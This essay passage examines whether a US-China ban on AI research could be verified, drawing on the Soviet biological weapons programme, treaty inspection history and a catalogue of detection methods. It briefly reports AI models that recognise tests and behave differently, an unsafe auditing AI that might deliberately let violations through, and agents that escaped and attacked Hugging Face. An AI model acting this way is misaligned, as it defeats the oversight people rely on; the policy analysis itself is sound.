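A treaty would not remove the constitutional limits, since American courts do not let treaties override the Bill of Rights. The United States could promise to license AI training but might be unable to promise that its researchers would stop publishing. China's government could promise both, so in negotiations over a research ban it might have more reason than the United States to doubt that the other side could comply.

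## Whether secret state programmes can be detected: biological weapons and AI

A promise to stop AI research would reassure American and Chinese officials only if they could tell whether the other country was keeping it. The Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 to give up biological weapons, but was already violating the treaty when it took effect. It built the largest biological weapons programme in history, and Western governments learned the programme's scale only after one of its laboratory directors defected in 1989.

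### A treaty without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The British draft prohibited research as well as production and provided for on-site inspections (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The Americans and Soviets removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

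In 1968 the British ambassador said that a fully effective inspection system was "beyond the wit of man" (quoted by James Revill in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, ed. Ajey Lele, 2025). Other governments feared that inspectors would learn military and commercial secrets. Under the convention's final text, a country that suspected another of cheating could consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

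A few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its weapons programme, partly under pressure from Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West. Zilinskas (2016) argues in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Ovchinnikov cared little for weapons but knew that the party would pay for them. People credit him, perhaps wrongly, with saying that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Under an AI ban, researchers whose field had been banned might make a similar case to their government for a secret exemption.

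Biopreparat, the organisation that concealed the programme, was officially a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, but it took orders from a directorate of the military's General Staff. The cover was convincing because much of it was true. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that Biopreparat's staff divided their time about evenly between new weapons and cures. Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran 40 to 50 facilities, and the army tested weapons on an island in the Aral Sea. At its peak the programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people. Seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving an order.

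Few of these people knew what the whole programme was for. The Soviet government classified it more highly than nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons were legal. Zilinskas lists the good chance of keeping the programme secret among the main reasons the leadership went ahead. Although a secret weapon cannot deter anyone, it can surprise an enemy who has prepared no defence.

### The outbreak and the defector

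In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, and the wind carried them over part of the city and six villages. They killed at least 68 people, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised the outbreak at the first BWC review conference in 1980, but it had no right to send inspectors. The Soviet military moved production to Kazakhstan.

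FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes the intelligence that American agencies collected in the 1970s as meagre and often dubious. Much better information came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

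Exposure did not end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, British and American leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Soviet documents show that he knew about it. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted it and promised to abolish it, but left the officers who ran it in their jobs. That September Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to British and American visitors, then dragged out talks over the details until the three countries gave up in 1996. Three of these laboratories were still closed to foreign visitors when Zilinskas wrote 20 years later.

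Foreigners did get into the civilian half. The United States and the European Union paid to convert the institutes of Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry to peaceful work, and Leitenberg writes that their access assured them that the work was now legitimate. Inspection therefore worked where Russia had a reason to allow it. The Soviet case is strong evidence that a large state can cheat on a treaty with no inspectors, but much weaker evidence of how well a state could cheat on a treaty that had them.

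### Why Moscow doubted Washington

The United States kept its promise, yet many people in the Soviet programme thought it was cheating. American intelligence officers may be partly to blame. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviets false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to suggest that the United States was secretly carrying on. The FBI and the Army had not told the rest of the government. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year.

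In their history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this deception "a horrendous mistake". They think it may have encouraged the Soviet programme by reinforcing a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their own. Leitenberg later concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. The party documents that researchers have obtained never mention it, but these date from 1986 onwards, long after the decision. The two judgements are compatible, since a false report can make a policy easier to defend without causing it.

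Real evidence that the Americans had stopped did not help much either. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured an American weapons laboratory that was becoming a cancer institute, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the Soviet programme that the Americans were still developing weapons and that they had to do the same. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew this was false. But ordinary scientists who believed it had less reason to inform on their own side.

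If the United States really did halt AI development, the Chinese government might not believe it either. Inspection would therefore help a country that intended to comply, because the country would have no other way to prove its good faith. Both governments would also have to stop bluffing about their own AI programmes, which intelligence agencies might find hard to accept.

### Why talks on biological inspections failed

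Suspicions about Sverdlovsk and other incidents led governments to return to the question in 1991. A group of experts identified 21 possible ways to check compliance, and from 1994 diplomats tried to write them into a binding protocol. By early 2001 their draft still contained over 1,000 bracketed passages on which they disagreed. The chairman offered a 210-page compromise. In July the United States rejected both the compromise and the approach behind it, and the negotiations collapsed.

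American officials argued that inspections would expose biodefence work and trade secrets without reliably catching cheats. They also thought their own intelligence was good enough. The United States took most of the public blame, but D. B. Venkatesh Varma, who negotiated for India, writes in Lele's collection that others had serious objections too. Russia opposed investigating unusual disease outbreaks, which was how the world had first heard of Sverdlovsk. China, India, Pakistan and Iran wanted agreed limits on other countries' export controls for biological materials.

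Biology also made the technical problem harder. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists dangerous chemicals and sets amounts above which a country has to declare them. An equivalent limit for microbes would mean little, because they multiply. Bacteria that divide every half-hour increase about a thousandfold in five hours, so a laboratory under the limit could exceed it within hours. Model weights pose the same difficulty because they can be copied. Chips do not, and an inspector who counts them can expect to find the same number a few days later unless somebody has moved them.

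Governments agreed in 2022 to discuss verification again, in a working group on strengthening the treaty. In December 2024 the group nearly created a scientific body to study verification. The plan stalled after one delegation objected that the rules did not allow a special conference to adopt that part before the rest. The treaty has a permanent staff of four, with a budget of $2.1 million a year.

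The BWC still has no inspectors more than half a century after it opened for signature. At the working group's ninth session in August 2026, delegates made some progress on the scientific body but remained divided over trade in biological materials. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that delegates had five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a review conference in 2027.

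### What inspectors do for chemical and nuclear treaties

Countries accept a good deal of inspection under other treaties. The IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, carried out 2,975 verification missions in 2022. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspected 241 industrial sites a year. Most of these visits check that a known site is being used as declared, which makes it difficult to misuse that site but does not reveal undeclared ones. Before 1991, Iraq did some of its nuclear weapons work at a nuclear centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, in buildings they never entered.

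To expose hidden sites, the chemical weapons treaty lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and the other country may not refuse. No member has used this right, perhaps because a government that accused another and found nothing would be embarrassed. The treaty has also not always stopped violations. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017.

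Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests to examine how many inspections are enough. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so someone would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

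If, for example, 50 tremors a year looked suspicious, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose at random, three visits would catch at least one test 28% of the time, and seven visits would do so 55% of the time. Real inspectors would choose better, but even seven visits would leave considerable doubt. The two sides never agreed on a number of visits. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

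The negotiators of 1963 and 1972 avoided intrusive inspection by leaving out whatever required it. If American and Chinese negotiators did the same, they would probably limit large training runs, which inspectors can check at data centres, and leave research unrestricted. Such a treaty would be easier to sign than the MIRI draft, but cheaper training methods would gradually make it less effective.

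Daley mainly warns that verification problems make each other worse. Records detailed enough to prove what a data centre was doing may also reveal how a company trains its models or what an army uses them for. If the parties hide those details, doubt remains, and the treaty's domestic opponents can use it to demand more access. Better software for analysing the records helps inspectors find violations but also infer secrets.

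He applies this to a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size but could continue them, giving each warning of what the other was doing. He thinks this is plausible only if neither expects a short lead to become permanent, since a country hoping to win for good would not want to give warning. A ban would go further by requiring both to stop. It would partly ease the problem of secrets, because methods for training the next model are worth less to a company that is not allowed to train it, but military uses of existing models would remain as sensitive as before.

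### Twenty-eight ways to check on research

If a treaty restricted research, inspectors would need to know more than where the chips were. Scher's catalogue of 28 methods, published in June 2026, is the fullest attempt to explain how they could find out. He considers three kinds of violator: a government with a secret project, a known company that breaks the rules, and academics or small groups who continue the research because they believe in it.

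How hard it would be to detect a secret AI project depends on how many people inspectors would have to watch. Counting only technical staff at the leading AI companies gives a few thousand, while counting every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company gives tens of millions. Scher's estimate is tens of thousands, about as many as the Soviet biological weapons programme employed. A government could learn most of their names, but a secret project would need only a small fraction of them, for example 1%, or 300 out of 30,000.

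#### Finding hidden projects

Eight of the methods are meant to uncover undeclared projects. Scher puts whistleblowers first. The American financial regulator gives people who report fraud 10% to 30% of the money it collects as a result, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Asylum would matter most in countries where an informant's relatives might suffer for the report.

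Intelligence agencies could also look for signs of a secret programme, such as unexplained hiring or payments for chips. In arms control treaties since the 1970s, states have promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other monitoring equipment. Agencies could also read what scientists publish, as the IAEA does, and notice when they stop. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A ban on publishing AI research would remove this clue, since honest researchers would stop publishing too.

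Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the chemical weapons treaty already allows inspectors to do at the sites they visit. They could search buildings with a warrant from an international judge, and Scher suggests that the host country should have to approve the judge's appointment. Scher also includes lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they work, and would treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

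#### Watching known laboratories

Twelve methods apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. These organisations would still run existing models, so they would keep staff and computers that could easily be switched back to forbidden work. Auditors could work there full time, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have done at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

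An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors would not see the company's secrets. Scher favours this kind of automation, but someone would have to check that the system saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. If the system were unsafe, it might also let violations through deliberately.

Several of the other methods rely on paperwork. Five or more employees from different departments might regularly sign a statement that no forbidden work was going on, much as American executives certify their company's accounts. This is cheap, and Scher admits that it would do little against a competent cheat, but it could still help by making more people personally responsible for a lie. Researchers might also have to register their plans in advance. This would mainly prevent accidents, but anyone who ran an unregistered experiment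 could not easily claim to have misunderstood the rules.

Inspectors could test a company's models for abilities that its declared work did not explain. A sudden improvement would suggest that somebody had found a better method or used more chips. But a company could hide its best model, and some models now recognise tests and may behave differently during them.

#### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors could use five methods on chips they have already located. The most promising is to review the code of each training run for techniques that nobody had published before the ban. A secret team might develop a better technique on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to get the full benefit, and inspectors would be watching the large clusters. They might therefore catch the team when it tried to use its discovery, even if they had missed the research.

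Monitoring finished models is harder. An AI system could do forbidden research by answering questions and writing code, so inspectors would have to screen what people asked it. Many companies already screen for other misuse, but users can disguise their requests or avoid screening altogether by running a model on a few unmonitored chips. Inspectors could instead restrict chips to running approved models. The closest precedent, software meant to stop people copying films and music, has a poor record.

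#### Keeping tools out of reach

The last three methods are really prevention, as Scher acknowledges. Governments would try to stop developers from building AI systems that can do AI research, stop any that exist from spreading, and keep the leading companies' methods and data secret. He suggests, for example, that computer code might make up at most 5% of a model's training data.

Prevention would have been easier before AI agents could do most of the work of building a model and before people could download capable models. Scher also doubts that a company could protect its files from a determined foreign government. Prevention could still slow the spread of systems more capable than today's.

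He is unsure how easy verification would be and thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem. A hidden project needs both experts and chips until AI can do the research itself. After that, it needs only chips, so interviews and whistleblowers become much less useful.

Some of these methods might have exposed the Soviet programme earlier. A right to visit Sverdlovsk within days of the outbreak would have helped, and auditors living at Biopreparat's institutes would have had a fair chance of noticing that half the staff worked on weapons. They would probably not have reached the closed military laboratories. An AI treaty would have the same gap if governments exempted their military data centres.

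### Which would be easier to hide?

Whether a secret AI programme can be detected depends heavily on how large a training run it needs. The table compares the Soviet biological weapons programme with two hidden AI projects, each with a main training run of about a month. The staff numbers for the AI projects are rough guesses.

| | Soviet biological programme | AI run of 10^26 FLOP | AI run of 10^24 FLOP |
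| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 25,000 to 32,000 | Perhaps a few hundred | Perhaps ten |
| Buildings | 40 to 50 facilities and a test island | One very large data centre, or several smaller ones | Part of an ordinary building |
| Power | Much like that of other drug factories | 70 megawatts for the chips alone | 0.7 megawatts |
| Purchases | Fermentation tanks, nutrients and laboratory animals, which drug companies also buy | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
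| Likely informants | Scientists, soldiers, and doctors who treat victims of a leak | Staff, builders, chip suppliers and the electricity company | One of the staff, or whoever sold the chips |

The larger AI project would be easier to find than any single Soviet laboratory. A state could disguise it as an ordinary commercial data centre, just as the Soviet Union disguised weapons plants as vaccine factories. But under a treaty like MIRI's, inspectors would visit commercial data centres too, so the disguise would not keep them away. The smaller project would be much harder to find, mainly because it would need so few people.

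If 25,000 people worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme for 17 years before the first of them defected, they put in 425,000 person-years. At the same rate, an AI project with 100 staff would have about one chance in 1,400 of a defection over three years. AI researchers might be far more likely to talk, because many of them travel and some think the work could kill everyone. If they were a thousand times as likely, the chance would rise to about one in two. This estimate rests on a single defector from a closed country, so it supports only a general caution against relying too much on informants to detect small projects.

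Accidents might also reveal an AI project. The world heard about the Sverdlovsk accident because people died. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which is how Hugging Face learned that they had got out. But a state that kept its models off the internet could prevent most such signs.

The short duration of an AI run would also help a cheat avoid detection. Western governments took 17 years to get a clear picture of the Soviet programme, whereas either AI run would be over in a month. Most of the opportunity to detect a run would come beforehand, while the cheat was gathering chips, arranging power and recruiting staff. These preparations would probably take a year or more for the larger run, but might take weeks for the smaller one.

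### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. They held their first dialogue in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next round was due by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

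In the dialogue's name, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind, so the name does not mean that the two countries are negotiating over superintelligence. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), but the Chinese government's announcement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts). In both texts, the two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits", which obliges neither to declare a data centre or stop a training run.

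Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described their public positions as far apart. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government has explained how this would work.

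Small steps sometimes lead to larger ones. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the partial test ban. But each could detect, from outside the other's territory, most of the tests the treaty banned. Human control of weapons can't be checked this way, because a missile's path doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the target. Daley's plan for declaring large training runs would be easier to check, and neither country would have to stop anything to try it.
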